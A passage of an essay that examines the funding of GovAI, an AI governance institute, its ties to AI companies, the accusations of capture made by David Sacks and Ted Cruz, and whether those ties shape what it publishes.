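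Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. A more ordinary explanation is that grantmakers can doubt that a campaign for a pause will work. But Coefficient Giving conceded in October 2025 that it supplied a concentrated share of the money for AI safety, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer discloses in the article that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so at least one grantee has published criticism of its main funder.

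The problem could grow because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer estimated in March 2026 that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation then. Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for new money from AI. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* stresses that this money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. A grantmaker in that position would have more to give if AI companies did well, even if none of its staff owned shares in them.

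GovAI says it does not accept donations from for-profit organisations. This rules out the most obvious kind of influence and distinguishes GovAI from the scientists whom tobacco companies paid directly, a comparison that critics of technology companies often draw. But the rule does not cover a company's founders, employees or shareholders, who could donate their own money directly or through a grantmaker.

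METR has a stricter rule. It told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. A similar rule would suit GovAI now that it advises companies on their safety frameworks. GovAI also reported one large anonymous donor in 2023 and several in 2024. It may know who they are and have checked them for conflicts of interest, but outsiders can't check.

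GovAI has said it wants more varied funding. In its 2023 report it expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and a year later it expected to hire one in 2025. Its 2025 report does not repeat the aim, though by then GovAI also had support from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Having several funders protects GovAI if one of them changes its mind or runs out of money, but gives much less protection against an assumption they all share. Transformer expects Longview to receive donations from Anthropic's employees as well.

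### Who gains from regulation

The capture argument applies to GovAI's conclusions as well as its connections. Howard warned in 2023 that licences would concentrate power in a few companies, and accusations of capture have since become part of American politics. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. GovAI also argues for regulating frontier developers, and two of its senior staff have gone to Anthropic, though Sacks was not talking about GovAI.

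In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. American law requires people to register if they do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government. Cruz said that GovAI had commented on federal proposals, had lobbied officials in Washington, and was about to hold a conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute. He saw this as part of a European campaign to impose "heavy-handed regulation" on American technology.

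Senator Ted Cruz's letter documents GovAI's work with a British agency, but it gives no evidence that British officials directed what GovAI told American officials. Much of its argument rests on where GovAI's leaders live and where its main office is. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* quotes GovAI's reply that it is "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. Cruz also complained that draft guidance from the US standards agency, NIST, cited GovAI several times. He had a motive to exaggerate a foreign group's influence, but readers can check the citations in the draft.

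Sacks and Cruz could both be partly right about regulation, because a rule can burden every company and still help the largest. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 25 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Exempting small developers removes much of this advantage. GovAI's 2025 proposal for a British regulator would do this indirectly, because it could apply only to models above a very high compute threshold.

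The British case also counts against the idea that GovAI was proposing what the companies wanted. Ministers held off on legislating partly because they feared developers would invest elsewhere or withhold their best models. If the companies had seen the regulator GovAI proposed as protection from competitors, they would have had good reason to tell ministers so.

### What the ties have produced

Close ties to AI companies give GovAI knowledge that it could not easily get otherwise. Developers know which tests they can run before a release, how long these tests take and which records they already keep. A proposal that ignores such details may be impossible to follow. Contact with companies has also produced results unflattering to them. For example, GovAI's 2023 survey could compare the views of company employees and academics on notifying governments only because the employees had answered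 it.

Companies' use of GovAI's advice is a weaker argument for staying close to them. They ask GovAI for advice, but they have mostly adopted the practices that leave them in control. An adviser who wants companies to keep asking has a reason to focus on recommendations they will accept, so the companies' requests are poor evidence that the advice is demanding enough.

GovAI has taken several positions that would burden AI companies, including while Dafoe was president. In 2023, its researchers argued that governments might need to license frontier models. They also proposed that when one company's model failed a safety test, every leading developer, including Dafoe's employer, should pause related work. Others wanted cloud providers to report their largest customers, and wanted the same duties to cover Google's own data centres. GovAI also published work that year on how the market for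 foundation models could become concentrated in a few companies.

GovAI's sharpest criticism of what companies do came in a 2025 paper on clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful. In it, Williams and four colleagues, all from GovAI, objected to a practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, naming both companies. The proposal for a joint pause also came from GovAI researchers alone. "Frontier AI Regulation", which had company authors, was bolder than either paper in suggesting licences but hedged the suggestion heavily. Anderljung said this often happens when a paper has many authors.

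Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, and their subjects differ. Comparing GovAI's work before and after Dafoe left does not help much either, because when he left, most companies had not yet published the frameworks that Williams and colleagues criticised. The papers still suggest that GovAI should write its judgements of company conduct without company authors, and instead invite the companies to correct factual errors.

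GovAI's publication lists for 2023 and 2025 contain no title about copyright, breaking up large AI companies or an outright ban on building superintelligence. These gaps are hard to interpret. Titles are a crude guide, and an institute of GovAI's size cannot cover everything. Its funders' interest in catastrophic risk would explain the absence of titles on copyright just as well as a wish to spare the companies would. But it would not explain the absence of titles on a ban, which some people who worry about catastrophe support.

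The lists also contain no ranking of how responsibly the companies behave, which GovAI gave in 2021 as an example of work that would need conflict-of-interest rules. In 2024 its researchers published a rubric for grading safety frameworks and left the grading to others. GovAI had the expertise to grade the companies itself, as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have since done, but low grades might have made the companies less willing to ask for its advice.
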